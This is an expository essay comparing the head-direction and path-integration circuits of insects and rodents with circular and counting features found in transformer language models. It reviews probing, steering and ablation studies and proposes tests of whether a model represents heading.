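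In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025), flies kept the same goal angle relative to a bar even after twelve hours without seeing it. If the offset had changed during that time and the goal was stored as a position on the ring, the flies should have chosen a new angle. Perhaps their learned links between the bar and the ring survived and restored the old offset, or perhaps the long-term goal is stored in some other form. The researchers could not yet silence the E-PG cells in this task, so they don't know whether the behavior depends on them.

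### Facing one way and travelling another

A fly blown sideways by the wind moves in a different direction from the one it faces. To keep track of its position, it needs to know its direction of travel. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found a separate bump for direction of travel in the hΔB cells of the fan-shaped body, a structure near the ellipsoid body.

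Lyu and colleagues showed tethered flies in flight a bright dot that turned with the fly's steering, like a distant landmark. Below it, a field of dimmer dots streamed past as it would if the fly were moving forwards, backwards or sideways. The E-PG bump followed the bright dot, as a heading signal should. When the dimmer dots simulated forward travel, the hΔB bump aligned with the E-PG bump. When they simulated travel in other directions, the two bumps separated by the angle between the simulated direction of travel and the direction the fly faced. In 13 flies tested with six directions 60° apart, the separation was about 60° or 120° for the sideways directions and 180° for travel straight backwards. In flies walking on a ball, the bumps usually aligned but separated as predicted when a fly walked sideways or backwards.

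The direction of travel in the world is the heading plus the angle of travel relative to the nose. The fly's brain computes this sum with four vectors, at 45° and 135° to either side of the nose. Each vector's length depends on the fly's speed in that direction. Suppose a fly faces 30° clockwise of north and moves at one unit of speed, 60° to the right of its nose. The table gives the projection of its velocity onto each of the four directions, with clockwise angles positive.

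| Axis relative to the nose | Projection of the motion | Axis relative to north |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | cos 105° = −0.26 | −15° |
| 45° | cos 15° = 0.97 | 75° |
| 135° | cos 75° = 0.26 | 165° |
| −135° | cos 195° = −0.97 | −105° |

The negative projections can be set to zero, because each one points opposite a positive one and adds no information. That leaves a vector of length 0.97 at 75° and one of length 0.26 at 165°. Their northward parts, 0.25 and −0.25, cancel, and their eastward parts, 0.93 and 0.07, add to 1. The fly is therefore travelling due east, at 90°, which is its heading of 30° plus 60°. If it flew straight backwards, the two rear axes would have equal projections of 0.71, and the sum would point to 210°, opposite its heading.

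Neurons can add vectors in this way if each vector is a wave of activity across the fan-shaped body. The wave's height gives the vector's length, and the position of its peak gives the angle. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021), which maps the connections between the cells, points out that two such waves of the same frequency add up to a third wave, just as two vectors add up to a third vector. In the example, 0.97 cos(θ − 75°) + 0.26 cos(θ − 165°) equals cos(θ − 90°), apart from rounding.

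The four waves begin as copies of the heading bump in cells called PFNd and PFNv. The wiring shifts each copy 45° to the left or right, and hΔB cells add a half-turn to the PFNv copies by sending their output to the opposite part of the ring of directions. The streaming dots changed the heights of the waves as the model requires. When Lyu and colleagues added the waves at their measured heights, weighting each equally, the predicted position of the hΔB bump closely matched the real one. Lu, Behbahani and colleagues also found that the fan-shaped body converts movement relative to the body into movement relative to the world (*Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, 2022).

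The evidence this circuit provides about what the E-PG signal represents does not depend on which way the fly decides to turn. The circuit adds the angle of travel, measured relative to the fly's nose, to the E-PG signal. The sum gives the correct direction of travel only if the E-PG signal represents heading. If it already represented direction of travel, the circuit would count the sideways angle twice. Lyu and colleagues also blocked the E-PG cells' output in walking flies and monitored PFR cells, whose main input comes from the hΔB cells. The PFR cells still showed a bump of activity, but it no longer followed the landmark. The travel signal therefore depends on the heading signal to stay aligned with the world.

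## What has been tested on circular features in language models

Interventions are much easier in a transformer than in a fly. Moving the bump in a fly takes genetic engineering and a laser, whereas researchers can read and overwrite any activation vector in a transformer. They have intervened on circular features since 2024, mostly in small models that anyone can download.

### Finding the circles

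Many researchers had assumed that language models store each concept along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. A circle is a simple example. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, so the circle can't be split into two independent features.

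Researchers have looked for circular features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Because covering a circle takes many similar dictionary vectors, they sorted the dictionary into groups of similar vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups gave loops, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had loops for days and months.

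The method had no information about the calendar, so the order is good evidence for the correlation claim. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven days can be arranged around a loop in 360 orders, and twelve months in about 20 million. The researchers picked out these groups by eye and plotted the dimensions that showed the circles best, which makes a chance match more likely, but chance can hardly explain the order of the months.

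### Circles that a model doesn't use

Engels and colleagues then asked models to do date arithmetic, such as "Two days from Monday is". The table shows how many each model got right.

| Model | Weekday sums (of 49) | Month sums (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 does about as well as random guessing, which would get about 7 weekday sums and 12 month sums right. Since GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the sums, something other than calendar arithmetic must have produced the circles.

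Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to word counts. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. June and July occur together more than June and December do, and the same holds for any other pair of months with those intervals. The researchers studied word-embedding models, which give each word a single vector and learn only from such counts. They proved that if the counts depend only on the interval, the vector for month j has these components, apart from an overall scale:

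a₁ cos(2πj/12), a₁ sin(2πj/12), a₂ cos(4πj/12), a₂ sin(4πj/12), and so on

The first pair of components completes one cycle per year, and the second pair completes two. Their sizes depend on how quickly co-occurrence fades as the time interval grows. If it fades over about half a year, a₂ is roughly half of a₁, so a plot of the two largest components shows a circle. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models both matched this prediction.

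The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months. They left out May, which has other meanings. Each month's co-occurrence counts with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to put the months in order. Counts with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not enough. The order therefore doesn't depend on texts that list the months.

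Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, generalise the proof to show that cyclic symmetry in the counts produces circles and other symmetries produce other shapes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments on small autoencoders, which only have to reproduce their input and so don't need to calculate with dates. The researchers chose the correlations in the artificial data, which included a set of synthetic months, and examined the geometry the autoencoders learned.

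A circle in calendar order is thus weak evidence that a language model uses the order. But the co-occurrence account explains where the circle comes from, and a feature that comes from word statistics can still represent the month. In the model by Skaggs and colleagues, a landmark also gains its connections to head-direction cells through repeated coincidence, and the cells can still signal heading. Researchers have to change the circle to find out whether a language model uses it.

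### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues changed the day represented in the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They took the activation vectors at the day's name and kept the top five principal components, the directions along which the vectors varied most. In these components they fitted a "circular probe", a linear map that sends the vector for day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the vector to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. They left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

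They did this for every sum and every alternative day or month, and measured how far the model's scores shifted from the original answer to the new one. In early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt that contained the alternative day. The effect disappeared after about layer 15, by which point the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt.

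When the researchers placed the vector at points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They also tested the plane that the autoencoder had found at layer 8. It worked almost as well there as a probe fitted to the date sums, with an average shift of 2.01 compared with 2.58. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a shift of 2.32, while the layer 8 probe had no effect. The autoencoder had not learned the plane from date sums, so the plane seems to be part of the model's general representation of days.

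This is good evidence for a use claim because a chosen change to the internal state produced a predictable change in the output, as it did when experimenters rotated the bump in flies. However, it doesn't show that the model uses the *order* of the days. Swapping two points would work just as well if the seven points lay on the circle in a scrambled order and later layers had learned which point went with which day.

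The circular probe is also a weak test of order. With five dimensions, a probe can place seven points almost anywhere. If all five distinguished the days, a probe could fit the days to a circle in a random order and still account for about five-sixths of the variation on average. Plots of the two largest components are better evidence for calendar order, because the order appears in them without a probe.

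### How a model does the sum

A model that used the order might add two days to Monday by rotating Monday's vector two-sevenths of the way round a circle. Researchers had found rotations of this kind in small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for them in ordinary addition. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

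The vector for a number a was close to a combination of nine terms: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each value of T gives a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. Adding the straight-line term a makes the shape a kind of helix.

Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36°, so 27 lies at 252° and 35 lies at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°. The 72° position represents 2, the last digit of the sum, 62. The circle with T = 100 gives a coarser estimate of the whole sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm.

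To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for the right one. They left the second number unchanged. The table gives the largest resulting rise in GPT-J's score for the right answer and, for comparison, the effect of using the right number's complete vector or only its nine largest principal components.

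| Task | Complete vector | Helix | Nine components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix did better than the general-purpose components on addition and subtraction, but worse on division, multiplication and solving for x. These models probably do not represent numbers with the helix alone.

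This experiment deals with the problem of arbitrary labels better than the weekday experiment. When the researchers fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no causal effect. When they fitted it in the correct order, numbers left out of the fit also landed in suitable places on the helix. With a hundred numbers and nine terms, the fit has much less freedom than a circle through seven days.

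The same mechanism may handle months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" They looked for small sets of dimensions whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. Up to layer 18, they could swap the month or the number of months at the final token with over 95% success. After that layer's calculation, they could no longer cleanly separate the inputs, but they could swap the answer. The answers did not form a circle at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

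At layer 18, the model seems to hold an ordinary sum. August is the eighth month, so six months after August is 14, which later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues took the internal sum from "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across such sums, it gave the matching month about as often as it answers unaltered month questions correctly. When they instead inserted the result of a month question into an addition, the model never output a month, and it output the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

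At this stage, the model distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of months. The sums instead had periods of 2, 5 and 10, like those in ordinary addition, and the same 28 artificial neurons helped to compute them for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

Feucht's team also found where some of the model's mistakes occurred. In 63% of the tests where the model gave the wrong answer to questions like "twenty months after October", its internal sum was still correct. The error came later, when the model converted the sum (30 in this example) to a month.

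This revises the conclusion by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the basic unit of computation in date sums. Their interventions still show that the circle at the day's name can determine which day goes into the sum. But at least in Llama 3.1 8B, the sum doesn't seem to involve rotating that circle. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral 7B, which may work differently. They also had to steer the number circles at ten times the normal strength, so other features probably contribute to the sum.

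### Between Monday and Tuesday

A head-direction bump can be at any point on its ring. Engels and colleagues tested whether the weekday circle is also continuous, with times of day falling between the days. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". The vectors for the early phrases moved slightly toward Monday and those for the late phrases slightly toward Wednesday, as expected if the circle represents time continuously.

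Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, went further by moving activations along the loop. They fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven answers at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved the activation along this curve in small steps, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line across the loop instead made probability jump between days that weren't neighbours. It also produced outputs about 2.7 times as far from the model's normal ones as steering along the curve did (0.93 compared with 0.34 on their measure). *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a curve that isn't a circle. The model's predictions there followed a bell curve, which became too wide partway through steering in a straight line from one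 centre to another.

Layer 28, however, is close to the model's output, so a vector there may mostly reflect the word the model is about to produce. An orderly change in the vector could then lead directly to an orderly change in the answer. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2 of the same model. This time the output hardly changed near each day's position on the circle and changed quickly in between. A small push to the vector had least effect at seven evenly spaced angles, one for each day. This was true both on the circle and at other distances from its centre, which is why the title refers to spokes.

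Part of the staircase comes from the model's output scores for the names of the days. Removing these scores weakened the staircase but didn't eliminate it. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model normally occupies, so they looked for ordinary inputs that would fill the gaps.

One experiment tested whether the angle on the day-of-the-week circle also tracks time of day, by varying the hour in "It was {time} on {day}" and keeping the rest of the sentence the same. If the angle tracked time continuously, it would change by about 51° over a whole day. The largest shift from a day's average position was 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it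 the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors moved toward the centre of the circle but stayed close to the angle of one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. In text from the web, vectors for the same day were widely scattered. To find out why, the researchers kept the preceding words fixed and put each of the seven days at the end in turn. Most of the scatter came from the context, which moved the vectors for all seven days together without rotating them.

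In sleeping mice, by contrast, the bump did not seem to occur more often in any part of the ring. This difference is evidence against the claim that the angle represents time, but not against the weaker claim that the model represents the day, because there are only seven days to represent.

### The day or its name

In most of these experiments, the day changes whenever the word does, so the circle might represent the word "Monday" instead of the day. Some results count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the circle represents only spelling. Karkada and colleagues found that when the context made clear that "May" was the month, the months' vectors became more circular from layer to layer, which spelling alone would not explain. In the date sums, Wurgaft and colleagues steered a loop organised by the answer, a day that the question need not name. But the model was about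 to output that day's name, so the loop could still represent the next word.

Wurgaft's team also assigned arbitrary words to the points of a grid or a cylinder and gave the model long lists of the words that a random walk would visit. After enough of the list, the activations formed a surface with the layout of the grid or cylinder. Distances along that surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's output predictions. A cylinder has one circular dimension, so the model had learned a circular feature from the prompt alone. The words' meanings and their co-occurrence in the training data therefore can't explain the layout. Their co-occurrence within the prompt still could, because neighbouring points on the surface are words that follow one another in the list.

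### Counting characters on a line

Path integration requires a quantity that the network updates as it goes along, and the name of a day is not such a quantity. The best-studied example in a language model comes from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model isn't given the length of each token in characters, so it has to add up the characters since the last line break, work out how wide the earlier lines were, and determine whether the next word will fit.

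The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. The words stayed the same at every width, but their positions on the line changed. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, nearly all of it within six dimensions. The curve is not a closed circle, because the count rises along a line of text and resets only when the line ends. Ten features from a sparse dictionary covered the curve. Each responded most at a particular range of counts, and the ranges grew wider as the count rose. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, but the features' overlapping tuning curves also resemble those of head-direction cells. T-Tech's *chasing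 the counting manifold in open llms* reports hill-shaped tuning curves in open models too, and warns that automatic labels for such features often miss what they do.

The model's count of characters starts roughly as a count of tokens. Several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, estimate the number of tokens since the line break and multiply it by about four, the average number of characters in a token. They then correct the result up or down according to whether the recent tokens are long or short, so the total tracks characters and not just tokens. When the researchers decoded the count after layer 1, it was typically off by about five characters.

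Removing the six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, a more specific effect than most lesions produce in rats. In a finer test, the researchers used a prompt with a line width of 50 characters. The last line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the part of the vector that held the count with the average for other counts. This alone changed whether the model broke the line.

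The model compares the count with the line width in a way that resembles steering in flies. An attention head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the head respond strongly near the end of the line. A single head responds similarly with 5 and 17 characters left, much as a head-direction cell fires at the same rate on either side of its peak. Combining several heads with different offsets resolves this ambiguity, and the fly's steering cells likewise use shifted copies of the heading signal.

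### Inputs that mislead the count

Gurnee and colleagues also stopped the model from correctly predicting a new line by inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminium while keeping the line the same length. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but in files that record changes to computer code, they sometimes attend instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section. "@@" had no such meaning in the aluminium prompt, but the heads attended to it as well as the line break.

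To check whether any stray characters would do this, the researchers tried 180 character pairs in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break moderately from 0.79 and left it the most likely prediction. The few pairs that disrupted it badly were mostly symbols from computer code. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to change the prediction more. The "@@" trick also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

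This is the clearest candidate for misrepresentation in these studies. The number of characters on the line is a fact about the text, with a real zero at the line break, whereas the zero of a rat's compass is arbitrary. Another reading is that the heads count from the last marker that looks like a starting point. The model would then be counting correctly from the wrong place, like a rat's compass that has realigned with a card someone moved. But the task is to fit words within a line, so the count should start at the line break, and by that standard it is wrong.

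The evidence for a miscount is also indirect. The main results show where the heads attended and what the model predicted. Diverting a head's attention could lower the probability of a line break without making the count wrong by any definite amount. Valerio and Taube, by contrast, compared the size and direction of the shift in a rat's cells with its homing error on each trip.

### Tracking turns and directions

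A few studies have looked for heading itself. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning on the spot. After each turn of 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360° to the left or right, the text named the object in view. After the last turn, the model had to name the object, or answer "unknown" if the person had not faced that direction before. People answered every question correctly, while the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning switched on, scored 96.6%.

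The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations of two weaker models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had scored 18.9% and 48.7%. In most layers, the probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the text states both. The absolute direction after the turn, which the model has to work out by adding up the turns, was much harder to recover. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it became easier up to about layer 20, then harder again.

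Even this weak signal may not be a running total. After the first turn, the absolute direction depends on that turn alone, and first turns make up about 28% of turns in the dataset, so a probe could do better than chance even if the model did not add up the turns. Yang and colleagues treated the four directions as separate categories and did not test whether they formed a circle.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It uses sequences of left turns, right turns and about-turns, and trains a probe to predict (cos θ, sin θ) for the current direction θ. But with only four directions, even a successful fit would be weak evidence of a ring. Four points have only three possible orders around a loop, so a random arrangement would match the compass order one time in three.

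Other work has focused on position. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes small GPT-2 models trained to move around a grid. The researchers could accurately decode grid coordinates from the middle layers of one model. That model could also compensate when they removed information from the direction words, which suggests that it had an internal map. Models trained differently lacked such a clear map and continued to depend on those words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes the positions of an agent and its goal from GPT-OSS-20B, but the prompt shows the whole grid, so the model doesn't have to track its own movements.

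The closest analogue to the fly's steering system is in a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that the model contains a highly accurate street map, although earlier researchers had concluded from its behaviour that it was very far from having recovered one. The paper also reports a "goal compass" that favours legal moves toward the destination. This compass encodes the direction of the destination, which is a different quantity from the direction a traveller is facing. The model's poor performance was partly due to problems with its signal for its own position. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal or suppressed interference with it, the model recovered much of its performance, which is evidence that it uses the signal to navigate.

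## Which of these tests can be run on a transformer

Researchers ran an experiment on the Manhattan model that would be very hard to do in a rat. After every move, they corrected the model's internal position by adding the vector for the taxi's actual intersection. According to *World Modeling in Transformers*, the share of long test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harder test, where they kept forcing the taxi off course, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

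Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses corrections of this kind to define misrepresentation. Harding offers three criteria for the claim that a network's activations represent some property of its input:

- Information: a probe, which is a small model trained to predict the property from the activations, succeeds on inputs outside its training data.
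- Use: reducing the information about the property makes the network's output worse.
- Misrepresentation: on some inputs, moving the activations toward the property's true value makes the output better.

Both interventions must leave information about other properties roughly unchanged and must change the output in a way that makes sense for the property. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were", still in the proportion of 99 to 1, the intervention has damaged something else. Removing information about heading should spread the model's answers over all directions.

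Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general. The objection matters for heading, which is useful in many tasks, but researchers can repeat the tests with several kinds of question. The same paper argues that a misrepresentation criterion is unnecessary because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes, since it already requires internal states to be accurate and the model to use them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more favourable. It describes a network that judges whether two faces show the same expression, and suggests that an internal state wrongly marking them as the same may help to explain a wrong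 output. Whether or not the criterion belongs in a definition, it is a useful test, because correcting an activation that merely correlates with heading should not improve the answers.

None of the three criteria establishes what the activations represent. Harding allows that when two properties occur together in the data, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. Researchers therefore still need to separate heading from the properties that normally accompany it, as they did in animals.

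| Evidence in animals | Version for a transformer | Result that would count against heading |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning under controls | Keep the heading and change the wording, the place and the number of turns | The decoded direction follows one of these instead |
| Landmark rotation | Disorient the traveller in a story, then mention a familiar landmark | The landmark never resets the direction |
| Cue conflict | Make turns and landmarks disagree by a known angle | The direction follows one cue however unreliable it is |
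| Loss of an input | Remove the turns from the text or from the activations | The tuning survives although nothing else fixes the heading |
| Coherence without labels | Find the loop without using headings, then compare it across texts | The points change their order from text to text |
| Matched errors | Decode the heading before a wrong answer | The decoded error does not predict the wrong answer |
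| Direct shifts | Rotate the internal angle and ask several questions | The answers do not turn by that angle |

Researchers have tried tuning controls, loss of an input, matched errors and direct shifts, but mostly for position or goal direction. They have found loops for the days of the week and the months of the year without using labels. None of the language-model studies described so far includes a landmark rotation or a cue conflict.

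### Probes that learn the task

An experimenter can plot a rat cell's firing rate against head direction without training anything. In a transformer, researchers usually have to train a probe first, and a powerful probe may compute the heading rather than read it from the activations. For example, if the activations contain only a list of the turns, a large enough probe can add them up.

A linear probe is safer than a nonlinear one because it can't multiply activations together. Suppose the activations contain the cosine and sine of two turns, a and b, separately. The cosine of the heading after both turns is cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which a linear probe can't compute from the separate values. If the probe recovers the heading across a wide range of turns, the model has probably combined them already.

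*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a check for whether a probe is memorising its labels. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task to get the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on headings and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it is less informative than one that scores 85% and 30%, which has a selectivity of 55. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones. The check is flawed because some of the accuracy on random labels can come from the model's activations, not just from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), that accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one.

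A probe can also exploit position in the text. If most travellers in a dataset face south after their second turn, a probe can do well by recognising the second turn. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares its probes with control probes that can succeed only by learning how common each label is at each position. All 50 real probes beat these controls.

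An untrained network is another useful comparison. A linear readout predicted the latitude of Manhattan intersections from a trained network's vectors with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A readout from a network with random weights reached 0.534, so training explains only part of the success.

The results for heading itself are mostly discouraging. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports that linear probes for orientation had an R² close to zero even at the best layer of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But the Qwen models answered only 23% to 28% of the orientation questions correctly, which is near chance, so they may not have represented heading at all. The test needs a model that can do the task. Of the downloadable models that Yang and colleagues tested without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B scored highest, at 72.8%. Written reasoning raised some models' scores much further,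 but if a model writes "now facing west", a probe may only recover the word from the text.

A stronger control would change how the text conveys heading. One proposal is to train a linear probe on stories that convey heading only through turns, then test it on stories that convey it only through a landmark. If the probe fails on the landmark stories, it was probably detecting a sum of turns, or the words for them, rather than heading.

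### A tower and a street sign

The card-rotation test has no exact equivalent in text. An experimenter can turn the card while the rat is out of the room, but a landmark in a story moves only if the text describes the move, and a good reader will then allow for it. The closest equivalent is to disorient the traveller in the story. After "you spin round until you lose track", the sentence "the tower to the north is on your left" should set the heading to east. If the direction decoded from the model does not respond to that sentence, it is at most a sum of the turns described in the story.

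A cue conflict, which a test of heading needs, is easier to arrange, but Yang and colleagues deliberately avoided contradictions in their stories. To find the attention heads that mattered, they altered the stories and compared the results. They reversed only the last turn, because changing an object or an earlier turn could have made the story contradict itself.

The following experiment is a proposal and has not been published. Researchers would give a transformer a story in which you face north toward a tower, then make three 90° right turns. The tower is now straight ahead, and a sign beside you reads "East Street". The researchers would then use a probe to decode a direction, measured clockwise from north, from the activations at the end of the story.

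| What the internal signal follows | Decoded direction |
|---|---|
| The sum of the turns | 270° |
| The tower | 0° |
| The turns and the tower, weighted equally | 315° |
| The last direction word | 90° |

Unequal weights would give other angles. If the turns have weight w and the tower has weight 1 − w, the decoded arrow has a northward component of 1 − w and an eastward component of −w. For w = 0.7, it points to about 293°.

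A probe could output 315° even if the model has not combined the two cues. Suppose the model keeps the sum of turns in one part of its activations and the direction given by the tower in another. A probe trained on ordinary stories, where the two agree, will draw on both, so in the conflict it will average them and output 315°. To guard against this, researchers could train one probe on stories with only turns and another on stories with only landmarks. If the model has a single heading signal, both probes should output the same angle in the conflict. If it has two signals, the turn probe will output 270° and the landmark probe 0°.

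The length of the decoded arrow also helps distinguish a single signal from an average of two. The arrows for 270° and 0° are (0, −1) and (1, 0). Their average, (0.5, −0.5), points to 315° but is only 0.71 long, whereas a single signal at 315° should have a length close to 1. With a single signal, the model should also answer "north-west" instead of dividing its probability between "north" and "west".

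Researchers would have to use several stories that vary the starting direction, the size of the conflict and the order of the sentences. If the order stayed the same, a signal that follows the most recent cue would look like landmark control. They could also vary how reliable the cues are. A heading signal should move toward the tower's direction if the story adds that you may have lost count of your turns, and toward the sum of turns if it adds that the tower stands on rails and often moves. A signal that is a fixed average of the two directions would not move in either case.

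The original story has no correct heading, so even a clear result can't show that the model is wrong. Adding a final sentence which reveals that there were really four turns makes the correct heading 0°, and any remaining bias toward 270° is then an error.

### Taking information away

The simplest way to remove an input is to replace "turn right" with "wait". If the decoded heading stays the same after this change in stories where only the turns determine heading, the probe must be reading something else.

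Researchers can also erase the information inside the network without changing the text. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* set the activations at all past direction words to zero, starting at a successively later layer each time. The model with an internal map no longer depended on those words by layer 8.

In the Manhattan study, the taxi's current intersection could normally be decoded 99.8% of the time on rides of 27 to 34 moves. Erasing the positions stored at earlier points in the ride cut accuracy to 14.8%, but erasing the past moves left it at 99.0%. Keeping only the last six positions was enough for 91.7%. The model therefore updates a running estimate of the taxi's position rather than adding up the whole route again at each step. A heading signal that worked by path integration should give a similar result.

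An ablation's result also depends on what researchers replace the original values with. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this among several choices that papers often leave unstated. Suppose a circular feature's normal activations lie on a circle of radius 5 whose centre is 20 units from zero.

- Setting the activations to zero moves them at least 15 units, far from anything the network normally computes with.
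- Setting them to their average moves them 5 units, to the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no heading.
- Copying them from another story keeps them on the circle but supplies a definite, wrong heading.

Replacing the feature's activations with their average resembles the case in which a rat's head-direction cells lose their bump of activity. Copying in activations from another input resembles an intact bump in the wrong place. If the model uses the feature as heading, averaging should scatter its answers and copying should rotate them. Setting the activations to zero could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to heading.

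*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless, but it can also activate circuits that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the result may seem to confirm the researchers' hypothesis. Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing a few dimensions of the activations can change a model's behaviour through such a circuit, but Wu and colleagues questioned how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes this dispute and constructs cases in which researchers know which interventions are misleading, then uses them to score detection methods.

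Removal can also be incomplete. Harding discusses a method that trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats the process until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe can still recover the property afterwards, and the deletions may damage information about other properties. A good control is to delete the same number of random directions. When the Manhattan team did this instead of erasing past positions, accuracy stayed at 99.8%.

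### Finding the loop without headings

Researchers could collect activations from many stories and use persistent homology to look for a ring that represents heading, as Fiete's group did with mouse neurons. They would use the headings only afterwards, to label the ring. The stories would need turns in steps much smaller than 90°.

The stories should reach each heading through different words, because word statistics alone could otherwise produce the loop. Researchers could then test whether the model has one code for heading by checking whether the headings keep the same order and spacing in stories about ships, city streets and dancers, much as a rat's head-direction cells keep their offsets from one another when a cue card moves.

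### Predicting the wrong answer

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closest to Valerio and Taube's homing experiment. At each step of a game, the researchers used a probe to decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

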